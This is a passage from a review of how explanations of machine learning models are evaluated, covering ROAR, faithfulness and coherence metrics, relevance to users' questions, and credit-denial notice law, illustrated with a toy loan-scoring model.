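One objection to ROAR is that it never tests the network that the attributions describe. *GANMEX* (2020) argues that, because ROAR scores a series of retrained networks, it is more a test of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. In the dataset from OpenXAI, feature C closely tracks A and D tracks B. Suppose a model uses C and D, and a faithful explanation names them. After C and D are removed, a new model can learn to use A and B instead and be just as accurate, so ROAR scores the explanation poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem of redundant features and suggest looking for a sharp fall in accuracy once every copy of the information has been removed. That would show that copies existed, but not which copy the original model used.

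In a later challenge to ROAR, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) altered finished attribution maps without using the model or the data. This cannot add information about the model, yet it often improved the ROAR result. They traced the improvement to a preference for blurry maps, which they found on three image datasets and also in a variant called ROAD. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already hinted at this preference, as smoothing one method's maps brought its ROAR result level with those of the two leading methods. Removing pixels according to a blurry map takes out whole patches, whereas scattered removal leaves neighbouring pixels from which a new network can recover much of the missing information. This may partly explain why the two SmoothGrad relatives did well, and it makes ROAR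 results for the gradient methods hard to interpret as evidence about their faithfulness.

### Planting the answer

Researchers can also test explanations on data they have built so that they know which features matter. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto*, trained models on synthetic data and then added a misleading feature only at test time. In their image task, this was a bright pixel in the corner of every image from one class. The model could not have learned this cue, so they counted any importance given to the pixel as an error. They report that widely used methods, including LIME and SHAP, are prone to this error.

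However, a model may react to something it was never trained to use. Tan and colleagues also tested occlusion and Integrated Gradients, both of which give exactly 0 to a feature that never affects the model's output. If either method highlighted the pixel, the network must have been responding to it, perhaps because it had never seen such a bright corner. The attribution would then have been faithful, even though the test counted it as an error.

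The artificial data with which Hooker and colleagues validated ROAR have a similar problem. Each of sixteen features has the form

xⱼ = aⱼz/10 + dⱼη + ε/10

where the label is whether z is positive, η is noise that all the features share, and ε is a little extra noise. Only four of the aⱼ differ from zero, so only four features contain any information about the label. Hooker and colleagues removed the other twelve first, as the worst possible ranking would. Without retraining, a least-squares model soon lost accuracy. With retraining, accuracy held until those twelve had gone. They conclude that deletion without retraining had mistaken a useless ranking for an informative one.

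But the original model probably did use the twelve features. The shared noise is roughly ten times as large as the signal, and features that contain only noise help the model estimate η and subtract it from the other four. A least-squares fit will therefore generally give them nonzero weights, and removing them harms the model because it loses this correction. Unusual inputs cannot explain the harm, since a linear model computes the same weighted sum for any input. The planted answer correctly identifies the features that contain information about the label, but not all the features this model relies on.

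Planted answers are also easiest to obtain for simple models. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) could generate true saliency maps from rules only for very simple models, and the results did not match what they later saw with more complex ones. For tabular data, *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) notes that comparisons with a known truth are relatively scarce. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, still finds too few benchmark datasets annotated with the expected explanation. He also cites experiments by Riccardo Guidotti in which focusing on high fidelity was misleading, because explanation methods missed relevant features or gave them the wrong weights.

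A recent alternative is to edit the model so that the correct explanation is known in advance. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) does this with language models to test measures of faithfulness for explanations written as text. This narrows the gap between what the data contain and what the model uses, provided that the edit changes only what the experimenters intended.

### Testing the tests

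Even when we don't know the correct explanation, we can check whether a measure gives consistent results. Tomsett and colleagues did this with methods from psychological testing, where a test must be reliable before it can be valid. They trained one network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and scored four saliency methods and an edge detector on 10,000 test images. They deleted pixels in order of attribution, starting from either the most or the least relevant, and correlated attributions with the effects of changing single pixels. They ran each test with two kinds of replacement pixel, once with the average colour and once with a random one.

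The colour used to replace deleted pixels affected which method ranked first. When Tomsett and colleagues deleted the most relevant pixels first, the gradient multiplied by the input ranked first with the average colour, and SHAP ranked first with random colours. Deleting the least relevant pixels first reversed the ranking, and the edge detector was among the best. They offer two reasons. First, edge-like maps give little relevance to large areas of uniform colour, and painting over those areas removes little that the network needs, whereas painting over an edge changes its contrast but leaves the edge in place. Second, SHAP and the gradient method also produce negative attributions, which caused problems on images the network classified with great confidence.

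They next asked whether a measure ranks the methods in the same order from one image to the next. Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic for agreement, is 1 if the order never changes and 0 if it is random, and researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest alpha was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector, so an average ranking over thousands of images was a poor guide to which map would score best on a new one. The changes in order may reflect real differences rather than measurement error. If one method describes the network better on frogs and another on ships, even a perfect measure would rank them differently on the two.

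Different measures also agreed poorly on the same maps. Across the five methods, the correlation between the single-pixel measure and most-relevant-first deletion ranged from 0.00 to 0.34. Versions of the deletion test that differed only in replacement colour had correlations between 0.57 and 0.77. Tomsett and colleagues studied a single network and dataset, and they say their results show what can happen rather than what always will.

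*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan and colleagues, 2022) evaluates metrics by their diagnosticity, the probability that a metric ranks the more faithful of two explanations above the other. Measuring this requires knowing which explanation is more faithful, and Shanklin and colleagues describe the study as comparing faithful explanations with random ones. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports average diagnosticity of 0.394 for a normalised form of comprehensiveness and 0.349 for sufficiency. Softer versions that account for the size of attributions reached 0.529 and 0.462. A coin toss would score 0.5, so these results are poor, although ties may explain part of the shortfall.

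One weakness of diagnosticity is that it assumes a real attribution method is more faithful than a random one. ROAR has its own faults, but it casts doubt on that assumption for three popular methods. Even a perfect diagnosticity score would show only that a metric distinguishes explanations from noise, while users usually have to choose between two plausible explanations. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) presents MetaQuantus, another approach to identifying reliable metrics.

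The problem extends beyond images and text to tables of data, the form in which lenders hold their records. In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023) compared metrics for local explanations of classifiers that use such data. They found that the metrics disagree, which leaves users unsure which explanation is the most faithful.

### One form for eight metrics

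Shanklin and colleagues wrote eight metrics in a common form, which they call the faithfulness functional, to find out where they differ. Each metric makes three choices:

- Comparisons: the altered inputs x′ that it sets beside the original input x.
- Assessment: the rule that says how favourable the model's response to each comparison is to the explanation.
- Aggregation: the way it combines these assessments into one value.

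In symbols, the faithfulness of an explanation e is

Faith(e) = 𝒜 over x′ ∼ ν of ℓ(s(x), s(x′))

where ν is the distribution of comparisons, ℓ the assessment and 𝒜 the aggregation. The explanation has to affect the comparisons, the assessment or both. Metrics for which lower is better change sign, so that a higher value always means a more faithful explanation.

| Metric | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
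|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | chosen perturbations of the input | minus the squared error of the predicted fall | mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | resets of groups of n features | the actual fall, paired with the group's total attribution | correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | the input without the rationale | the fall in the score | mean (of one value) |
| Deletion, most relevant first | inputs with more and more top features altered | the fall in the score | mean |
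| PGI | noise on the top features | the size of the change in either direction | mean |
| Sufficiency | the rationale alone | minus the fall in the score | mean (of one value) |

The table helps explain why two metrics disagree. Comprehensiveness and the deletion test use the same assessment and differ only in their comparisons. For the same reason, the gradient vector's infidelity on the loan model changed with the number of features reset together. Each reconstruction ranks explanations exactly as the original metric does. ROAR and the randomisation tests do not fit the form because it assumes a fixed model, and they change the model.

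### An incomplete requirement or bad instruments

Metrics could disagree for three reasons. Researchers might have different ideas of what faithfulness is. They might share an incomplete idea and fill in the gaps differently. Or they might be trying to measure the same quantity with instruments that make different errors. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the second explanation best fits their eight metrics.

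The eight metrics give different results because an explanation does not specify which claim it makes. Rival ideas of faithfulness don't account for the gaps, since all eight metrics use the same kind of evidence, the model's scores on the original and altered inputs. Measurement error doesn't account for them either. Each reconstruction matches its metric exactly, so the metrics define different quantities rather than measuring the same quantity with different accuracy.

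The loan model supports the view that measurement error does not fully explain why faithfulness measures disagree. Every altered input is a possible applicant, the formula gives each score exactly, and the resets involve no random sampling, yet the measures still rank the explanations differently. More accurate measurement would not remove that disagreement.

Shanklin and colleagues have a weaker case against rival ideas of faithfulness, because their form covers only metrics that use the model's scores. This excludes from the comparison any metric based on the view that a faithful explanation must describe the model's internal computation. They mention this view as an example of a rival conception, and they limit their conclusion to the kinds of metric they studied.

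An exact description of a metric also doesn't make it a good instrument. A thermometer beside a radiator measures the temperature there precisely, but it is a bad guide to the temperature of the house. In the functional, painting deleted pixels grey and painting them random colours are two different sets of comparisons, so they could count as two ways of completing the requirement. But someone who shows a user a saliency map is hardly claiming anything about random colours. Shanklin and colleagues accept that some choices, such as the reference used for removal, may belong to either the requirement or the instrument.

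One way to draw that line is to keep the claim being tested fixed and vary a detail that isn't part of it. If the result changes, the test is at fault. The deletion test on CIFAR-10 fails this check, because changing the replacement colour changed the winner. ROAR also does badly as a measure of how much a map tells us about the model, because blurring the map adds no such information but can still improve the result. The reversal between deleting the most and the least relevant pixels first is a mixed case. One order tests whether the highlighted pixels matter and the other tests whether the remaining pixels don't, so both results can be correct. But part of the reversal arose because grey paint didn't remove the edges.

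Instrument error is clearer in studies of language models. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), two automatic classifiers labelled the same 10,276 examples of a model's written reasoning as faithful or unfaithful. One labelled about 83 per cent faithful and the other about 70 per cent. They agreed on 73.1 per cent of the examples, but much of that agreement would have occurred by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.28. If both classifiers are supposed to detect the same thing, one of them is wrong on every example where they disagree, which is more than a quarter of the total.

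*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning* (2026) applied two faithfulness metrics to language models' explanations of their answers on ECQA, a set of commonsense questions. Averaged over four models, the metrics gave opposite results in 48 per cent of cases. This could be because they test different claims, because one or both are unreliable, or for both reasons, and the rate of disagreement alone doesn't show which.

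## Relevance to the question being asked

An explanation is relevant only to a particular question and purpose. The loan applicant's Shapley values, for instance, are no help if she wants to know which single correction would have got her the loan. Purpose matters because people ask the same question for different reasons. An applicant who asks why the lender turned her down may want to reapply, in which case she needs to know what she can change. If she suspects discrimination, she needs to know the lender's actual grounds, whether or not she can change them.

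*"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley et al., 2022) describes a hypothetical self-driving car that runs into a wall to avoid a pedestrian. A developer wants to know how the car interpreted its inputs, the owner may only need to know that it hit the wall to save a life, and a court wants to establish who is responsible for the damage. An explanation that serves one of them is useless to the others. The paper also considers what the audience already knows and what the system can find out about its own reasoning. A system may lack the information needed to answer even a clear question.

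### Why this rather than that

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. One of its main findings is that people ask contrastive questions. They want to know why one thing happened rather than another, even when they don't mention the alternative. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller calls what happened the "fact" and what the questioner had expected instead the "foil".

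His example is "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The foil could be that she left it closed, that she opened the window, or that Michael opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is that she left the door closed, but a bad one if the foil is that she turned on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that equally well.

Contrastive questions are often easier to answer than plain ones. Pointing to the six legs is enough to explain why a classifier labelled a picture a beetle rather than a spider. A full account of the label would also have to cover the wings, the eyes and everything else the classifier used.

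Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber do not think every why-question has an implicit foil. They recognise plain questions of fact, which people typically ask out of curiosity, as well as questions that contrast two properties of one object, two objects, or two times. A denied applicant nearly always has a foil in mind, but a developer exploring an unfamiliar model may not.

### The reference input is part of the question

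In a feature attribution, the reference input serves much the same purpose as a foil. Here are the applicant's Shapley values for four questions she might ask, each with its own reference input.

| Her question: why is my score higher than ... | H | U | D | Q | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| that of someone with a clean record? | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| that of someone whose only problem is high utilisation? | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
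| my neighbour's, who has a short history and high utilisation? | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| my own last year, when only my utilisation was different? | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The second row differs from the first only in that the reference applicant also has high utilisation. U gets 0 because both applicants have high utilisation, and H gets the whole 4 because a short history adds 4 to the score when utilisation is high. The leading reason changes from delinquency to short history, although the model and the applicant are the same. In the last row, the leading reason is utilisation.

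A foil is still different from a reference input. Miller separates the outcome that did not occur from the causes that did not occur, and a reference input belongs with the causes. The foil "approved" therefore doesn't determine the reference input, because thirteen of the loan model's sixteen possible records score 6 or less, and any of them could stand for an approved applicant. Someone has to choose one. If the software's default setting is used instead, the applicant gets an accurate explanation, but it may not answer the question she asked.

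### Which explanation answers which question

Three common questions need different types of explanation. The answers below take a clean record as the reference.

| Question | Type of explanation | Answer for the loan applicant |
|---|---|---|
| What contributed to the score? | Shapley values or Integrated Gradients | H 2, U 2, D 3, Q 2.5 |
| What would change the outcome? | counterfactual explanations | clear H, or clear U, or clear D and Q together |
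| What sufficed for the denial? | rationales that pass a sufficiency test on the decision | H, U and D, or H, U and Q |

The last two rows are connected because a correction gets the applicant the loan only if it clears at least one member of each of the two sufficient sets. H and U are in both sets, so clearing either one is enough. D is in one set and Q is in the other, so she would have to clear both.

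The middle question corresponds to what Miller calls a how-question, which asks which causes, if removed, would have prevented the event. Answering it requires interventions, such as running the model again with a changed input. But the applicant may not be able to make a change that works in the model. She can pay down her cards, but she can't quickly lengthen her credit history. *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists further criticisms of methods that claim to show people how to get a better outcome: the methods often fail to connect features to real-world actions, and they ignore that changing one feature can change others. Opening another card, for example, could lower an applicant's utilisation but would add an inquiry.

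### Adverse action notices

United States law specifies which question an explanation of a credit denial must answer. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires creditors to give denied applicants the principal reasons for the decision. As Shanklin and colleagues explain, the regulation's official interpretation requires those reasons to be accurate and forbids creditors to leave out any principal reason. Creditors do not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

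The interpretation does not require a particular method for choosing the reasons, but it gives two examples. Both pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below an average. One uses the average for applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and the other uses the average for all applicants, so they can produce different reasons. Both examples also assume that each factor has its own points, as on a scorecard. The loan model does not meet this assumption because it does not score a short history separately from high utilisation.

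The Wells Fargo procedure, by Nair and colleagues, can handle such a model because baseline Shapley values divide joint effects. Nair and colleagues leave the choice of reference open and discuss several, including the point on the decision boundary closest to the applicant, but their illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each predictor. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference near the boundary. A notice explains why the creditor denied the loan rather than approved it. An applicant trying to qualify needs to know where she fell short of the standard, and she can't learn that from a comparison with an excellent borrower.

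Shanklin and colleagues also object to dividing joint effects because the procedure can omit the factor whose correction would help most. The loan applicant's notice, for example, names delinquency and inquiries but not utilisation. Shapley values are the right basis for a notice if "principal reasons" means the largest shares of the gap in scores, but the regulation does not require that reading. One of the law's purposes is to help applicants improve their records or catch errors, which counts against it. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open because ranking factors by their individual effects has blind spots of its own.

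On the loan model, following their advice about the reference happens to answer much of their objection. The highest score that is still approved is 5.5, and the three records with that score all include a delinquency and recent inquiries. When the applicant is compared with any of them, D and Q get 0. Depending on which record the lender picks, H gets 4, U gets 4, or each gets 2. The notice would then list at least one factor whose correction would get her the loan. But she would not learn that clearing her delinquency and inquiries together would also work, and if the lender chose the record that gives H the whole 4, she would still have no reason to check her utilisation.

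Creditors must still give these notices, although federal policy on them has changed recently. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, stated that creditors using complex algorithms must still give accurate reasons. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, along with much other guidance. A final rule of April 2026 removed the regulation's "effects test", which concerned practices that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group. According to Shanklin and colleagues, neither step affected the notice requirement, its official interpretation or the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic. Congress intended the notices partly to deter that kind of discrimination, so that purpose still applies.

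In the European Union, by contrast, the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in the data would have led to a different result. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority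 or court, which then weighs the competing rights.

A complete and faithful description can therefore fail the European test because the person can't use it. A bare list of reasons may satisfy Regulation B but could also fail the European test, because it omits how the factors affected the decision. The Court's suggestion is close to a counterfactual explanation and would direct the loan applicant to her credit utilisation.

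### Asking people what they need

Relevance is harder to measure than faithfulness because it depends on people and their aims. One way to measure it is to ask people what matters to them. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) surveyed 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 crowd workers with investment experience. Participants imagined using an AI system for a purpose such as auditing it or making a decision with its help, then rated the importance of twelve criteria for explanations from 1 to 5. The crowd workers considered an investment tool and rated the criteria for five purposes. Each expert considered one of five applications, which included loan evaluation and medical diagnosis, and most rated the criteria for six purposes.

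None of the twelve criteria is called relevance, but several depend on what the user is trying to do. These are some of the experts' average ratings:

| Criterion | Improving a model | Supporting a decision | Auditing a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.61 | 4.14 | 4.54 |
| Completeness (covers everything the AI uses) | 3.67 | 3.11 | 4.37 |
| Interactivity (answers follow-up questions) | 3.33 | 4.29 | 3.89 |
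| Actionability (helps to determine what to do next) | 3.48 | 3.91 | 3.06 |
| Personalisation (fits the user's needs and preferences) | 2.67 | 3.43 | 2.57 |

Experts ranked completeness third for auditing and last for decision support. Their priorities varied significantly with the purpose but not with the application, which suggests that a loan officer and a doctor who both want help with a decision need similar things. However, each application had only about seven experts, so the survey could easily have missed differences between applications. It also left out contesting a decision, which many denied applicants would want to do.

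A survey of this kind records what people believe they would need, without having them use an explanation. People's approval of an actual explanation is weak evidence too. Gilpin and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer, in which people were satisfied with empty information as long as it had the grammatical form of an explanation. In *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI*, Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues (2023) find little evidence on how the properties that researchers measure relate to whether explanations are appropriate in real situations. They propose tracing these links in user studies, using a framework developed for recommender systems.

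Some researchers now use language models as raters. In *From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), three language models wrote 660 explanations of forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. Each model wrote some explanations with access to SHAP or LIME attributions and others from only the forecast and its context. Two language models then rated the explanations from 1 to 5. "Expert relevancy" was 3.97 with SHAP, 3.94 with LIME and 3.78 with neither, a small but significant gain. "Lay relevancy" was 4.32 with SHAP and 4.31 both with LIME and with neither.

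The results seem to show that attributions don't make an explanation more relevant to ordinary users, but the rubric for lay relevancy mainly measured how understandable the text was to someone without technical knowledge. A fluent text can score well on that without containing any information about the model being explained. The choice of language model to write the explanation affected the scores far more than the attributions did, and the highest-rated writer, DeepSeek-R1, was also one of the two judges. Lukassen and colleagues averaged the two judges' scores to reduce the bias this could cause. They acknowledge that they used no human raters and did not test whether the explanations would help anyone make better decisions.

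### Testing relevance with a task

Task-based studies measure whether people perform a task better with an explanation. Lai and colleagues describe earlier results for AI-assisted decisions as mixed at best. Explanations helped developers debug models and auditors find biases, but in several studies they made people more likely to follow a model when it was wrong.

Lai and colleagues tested whether tailoring explanations would help. Participants judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative with the help of a classifier, and LIME highlighted the words most important to the classifier's prediction. In the selective version, a second, small model predicted which highlighted words people would consider relevant to the judgement, and the display greyed out the rest. The classifier was wrong on half of the reviews so that the researchers could see whether people noticed its mistakes.

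In the first experiment, with 118 participants, the selective explanations were based on each person's own feedback on ten other reviews. These participants found the AI more useful and felt they understood it better, but they also reported more mental effort. Their accuracy did not improve significantly. The second experiment, with 161 participants, used pooled feedback from people in the first. When each participant saw a fresh random sample of reviews, accuracy rose from 74.6 to 81.8 per cent. Over-reliance, the share of wrong predictions that participants accepted, fell from 44.4 to 31.5 per cent. There was no such gain when everyone saw the fixed set of 20 reviews from the first experiment.

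Lai and colleagues blame the fixed set of reviews, because participants' mistakes were concentrated on two of them. That is plausible, but it means the benefit depends on which reviews people see. The gain would probably be smaller in ordinary use. The classifier is normally right about 80 per cent of the time, and if participants accepted right and wrong predictions at the same rates as in the experiment, the improvement would be about 4 percentage points instead of 7.

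It is also unclear whether participants learned more about the classifier. The filter greyed out words that the classifier had used. On the reviews the classifier got wrong, this raised the share of the remaining highlights that pointed to the correct answer from 35.9 to 43.5 per cent. The filter therefore added human knowledge about film reviews to the explanation. This helped participants with their task, and they felt they understood the classifier better, although some of the words behind its predictions had been made less prominent.

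### What a tailored explanation can hide

One objection to relevance as a goal is that an explanation fitted to what people ask can hide what they did not think to ask. A loan applicant who asks only how to get approved may learn that she should pay down her credit cards, but not that the lender also counted someone else's delinquency against her.

Lai and colleagues' first experiment shows that people can overlook many relevant words. Participants who had to list the relevant words in the sample reviews themselves named about 11 on average, and the ten most common were all positive. Those who instead commented on the classifier's list endorsed about 52, including "annoying" and "waste". The filter trained on the shorter lists often greyed out "best" and "like", which are plainly relevant to whether a review is positive.

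Lai and colleagues reply that selection is meant to keep people from being overwhelmed, not to deceive them, and that users should control what they see. They recommend displays that keep the whole explanation available, such as by greying out the parts that weren't selected. They accept that researchers still need to find out when selection causes people to miss something important. Their reply is more convincing for explanations on a screen than for a letter that gives two reasons, because the applicant cannot see what the lender left out.

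Another reply is that all explanations leave things out. Miller finds that people rarely, if ever, expect the complete cause of an event, and instead pick one or two causes from a great many. A notice listing the top two Shapley values is just as selective as a tailored one, but its selection ignores the applicant's question. This reply answers the objection when the explainer and the user want the same thing. It is less convincing when they don't, as when a lender wants to avoid a complaint. Miller observes that an explainer who wants to win trust might prefer a convincing explanation to a more likely one.

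Letting users ask follow-up questions helps those who know what to ask. Other users need a minimum explanation that doesn't depend on the question, such as the principal reasons that an adverse action notice may not omit. An explanation can also include its own limits. Liao and colleagues call this criterion "translucence", and both groups in their survey rated it among the three most important overall. For example, a lender could tell the loan applicant that the reasons come from a comparison with a clean record and that a different comparison would give different reasons.

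## Coherence within an explanation, across explanations and with prior knowledge

Coherence can mean agreement within an explanation, across a method's explanations, or between an explanation and what the user already knows, and each kind of failure calls for a different response. An explanation that contradicts itself is always faulty, but when an explanation contradicts the user's beliefs, the fault may lie in the explanation, the model or the beliefs.

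### Within one explanation

*A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues* (Zukerman, 2024) reviews what philosophers and psychologists have asked of good explanations. One requirement is internal consistency, meaning that the parts of an explanation do not contradict each other and together make an intuitively plausible whole.

The numbers in a feature attribution can contradict the text beside them, though they can hardly contradict each other. This happens if the lender presents the loan applicant's occlusion values as shares of her score, because the values add up to more than the score. Explanations written as text, including those that language models give of their own answers, can contradict themselves more easily.

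Researchers who build automated fact-checkers have formally defined coherence for explanations of why a claim is true or false. An explanation is locally coherent if no two of its sentences contradict each other. It has weak global coherence if no sentence contradicts the claim, and strong global coherence if every sentence implies that the claim is true. The researchers adjusted the two global definitions for false claims, because a good explanation of why a claim is false should contradict it.

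They tested these properties on explanations of health claims. Five people judged a sample of 25 claims, and language models trained to recognise implication and contradiction evaluated the whole test set. Even for explanations written by journalists and fact-checkers, the people judged only about 66 per cent locally coherent, and the models classified 52 to 55 per cent that way. For strong global coherence, the figures were 77 per cent from the people and at most 9 per cent from the models. The models probably applied the definition more literally than the people did, because a sentence of background information rarely implies the claim by itself. The human figures are rough, since the judges agreed with each other only 54 to 66 per cent of the time, depending on the type of question.

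Checking sentences in pairs can also miss a contradiction. Suppose the lender writes: "Only one problem counted against you. Your delinquency counted against you. Your recent inquiries counted against you." Any two of these sentences can be true together, so the letter is locally coherent by the definition above, but the three cannot all be true.

### Across a method's explanations

Suppose the lender tells the loan applicant that it denied her because of D and Q, her delinquency and her recent inquiries, and means that these two problems were sufficient for a denial. A second applicant has high utilisation, a delinquency and recent inquiries, but a long credit history. Her score is 3 + 2.5 = 5.5, so the lender approves her. Because she has both problems, her approval conflicts with the explanation given to the first applicant, whatever reason the lender gives for approving her.

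Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, turn this idea into an axiom. They study methods whose explanations are sets of feature values taken from the input, such as {D = 1, Q = 1}, and read each set as a sufficient reason for the output. The coherence axiom is:

If a model puts inputs x and x′ in different classes, then any explanation of x and any explanation of x′ must give different values to at least one feature.

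If E and E′ did not assign different values to any feature, some possible input could match both, and the method would have given sufficient reasons for putting that input in two different classes. The explanations {H = 1, U = 1, D = 1} for a denial and {H = 0} for an approval satisfy the axiom because no applicant can match both.

The axiom applies only to explanations presented as sufficient. If the lender means only that D and Q have the largest Shapley values, the other applicant's approval does not contradict the explanation. Her Shapley values, relative to a clean record, are 0, 0, 3 and 2.5, so D and Q contribute the same amounts to both applicants' scores.

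A method that checks every possible input satisfies the axiom automatically, because a set of values that guarantees denial cannot occur in an approved record. With many features, however, there are too many possible inputs to check. Methods therefore often check only a sample, such as the training data, and this can produce conflicts. Suppose the lender's explanation method uses only these four past applicants:

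| Applicant | H | U | D | Q | Score | Decision | Shortest explanation the sample allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 | denied | D = 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6.5 | denied | H = 1, Q = 1 |
| Cara | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | approved | D = 0, Q = 0 |
| Dev | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | approved | H = 0 |

Nobody in the sample with a delinquency was approved and nobody with a long history was denied, so Ann's delinquency looks sufficient for denial and Dev's long history looks sufficient for approval. But an applicant with both a delinquency and a long history would match both explanations, which imply opposite outcomes. The method can remove the conflict by lengthening Ann's explanation to D = 1 and H = 1, but nothing in the sample justifies adding H.

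The conflict in this example is unavoidable if the method insists on short explanations, since each applicant has only one shortest explanation. Amgoud and colleagues prove the general result with a different example. No method of this kind can guarantee all of the following for every sample:

- Feasibility: each explanation uses only feature values of the input it explains.
- Success: every input gets at least one explanation.
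- Coherence: the axiom above.
- Irreducibility: no explanation contains a value that it could drop without matching an input of another class in the sample.

Amgoud and colleagues define an "envelope" as a set of explanations with no conflicts of the kind above, each sufficient within the sample, that includes at least one for every input in the sample. They prove that a method satisfies the first three properties, Feasibility, Success and Coherence, if and only if it takes its explanations from an envelope and gives each input all the members that match it. Such a method does not satisfy Irreducibility or what they call Completeness, which requires returning every explanation that the sample does not refute.

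They argue that this trade-off is reasonable. The legal right to an explanation requires Success and the need to avoid errors favours Coherence, so explanations may have to include some unnecessary information. The amount can be large, as they show on a dataset of 101 zoo animals with 16 features. The shortest explanations are "gives milk" for why an antelope is a mammal and "has feathers" for why a crow is a bird. These conflict because an animal could in principle have both features, though none in the dataset does. One of their coherent methods keeps only explanations that conflict with no others, and its explanation for the antelope lists 14 of the 16 features.

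Another of their methods gives much shorter explanations. It fits a decision tree that agrees with the model on every animal in the sample, then explains the tree. For example, the antelope is classified as a mammal because it gives milk, and the crow is classified as a bird because it has feathers and does not give milk. But the tree and the model may differ on other animals, so Amgoud and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations may not be true of the model beyond the sample.

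Explanations can therefore be coherent but false. Suppose the lender's sample contains only the loan applicant and someone with a clean record. "Denied because of a delinquency" and "approved because of no delinquency" form an envelope, so they satisfy the axiom. But the lender would approve six of the eight possible applicants with a delinquency.

### Measuring coherence to test faithfulness

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, measure how often a method's explanations conflict with the model's predictions across a population. They treat this "internal coherence" as faithfulness and divide it into two measures. Write f(x) for the prediction and e(x) for the explanation of input x, and draw another input x′ from the same population. Then, for input x,

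consistency = Pr(f(x′) = f(x), given that x′ has the same explanation as x)

sufficiency = Pr(f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x) also applies to x′)

Averaging over x gives the method's scores. Sufficiency here is a probability, so higher is better, unlike in ERASER, where it is a loss of score. If the explanation for a model's label "savannah" is that the photograph "contains a zebra", sufficiency is the probability that other photographs with zebras get the same label, including any that the method explains by a baobab tree instead.

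Suppose the sixteen possible records are equally common and the lender's explanations name the two features with the largest nonzero Shapley values. All four applicants with a delinquency and recent inquiries then get the explanation "D and Q", but the lender denies only one of them, so consistency and sufficiency are both 1/4 for the denied applicant. The explanation "H, U and D" has a sufficiency of 1, because the lender denies everyone with those three problems.

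Dasgupta and colleagues prove that SHAP is perfectly consistent when it gives the full list of Shapley values. These values add up to the difference between the model's output and a fixed starting value, so two inputs with the same values must have the same output. Cutting the list to two reasons loses this property.

Gradients aren't fully consistent either, because they measure how the score changes but not its level. All four records with a short history and high utilisation have the gradient 4, 4, 3, 2.5, but the lender denies three of them and approves the one with no other problems. The gradient's consistency for the loan applicant is therefore 3/4.

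To see whether the measures work in practice, Dasgupta and colleagues trained a linear model to classify film reviews and compared four ways of highlighting words:

| Words highlighted | Estimated consistency | Estimated sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The word with the largest weight in the model | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Words chosen by Anchors, which looks for a rule that nearly guarantees the prediction | 0.54 | 0.61 |
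| The first word | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Every word | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first three rows are in the expected order, but highlighting every word should score 1 by definition. It scored 0 because every explanation in the test was unique, so there were no matching explanations to compare. Exact SHAP values had the same problem on six other datasets, where their estimated consistency was at most 0.03 even though it is provably perfect. Coarse rounding raised the estimate to 0.95 on a set of census records but left it at 0 on a chess dataset. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that no estimator can avoid this problem in general, because two methods can give identical explanations on any finite sample, all of them unique, while one has a true score of 1 and the other 0.5.

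The scores also depend on the population. If every applicant with a delinquency and recent inquiries also had a short history and high utilisation, "D and Q" would have a sufficiency of 1 even if the model stayed the same. In an experiment that divided the census records into two populations, Anchors had the highest consistency on one and SHAP on the other. Dasgupta and colleagues recommend measuring faithfulness again wherever a system is used.

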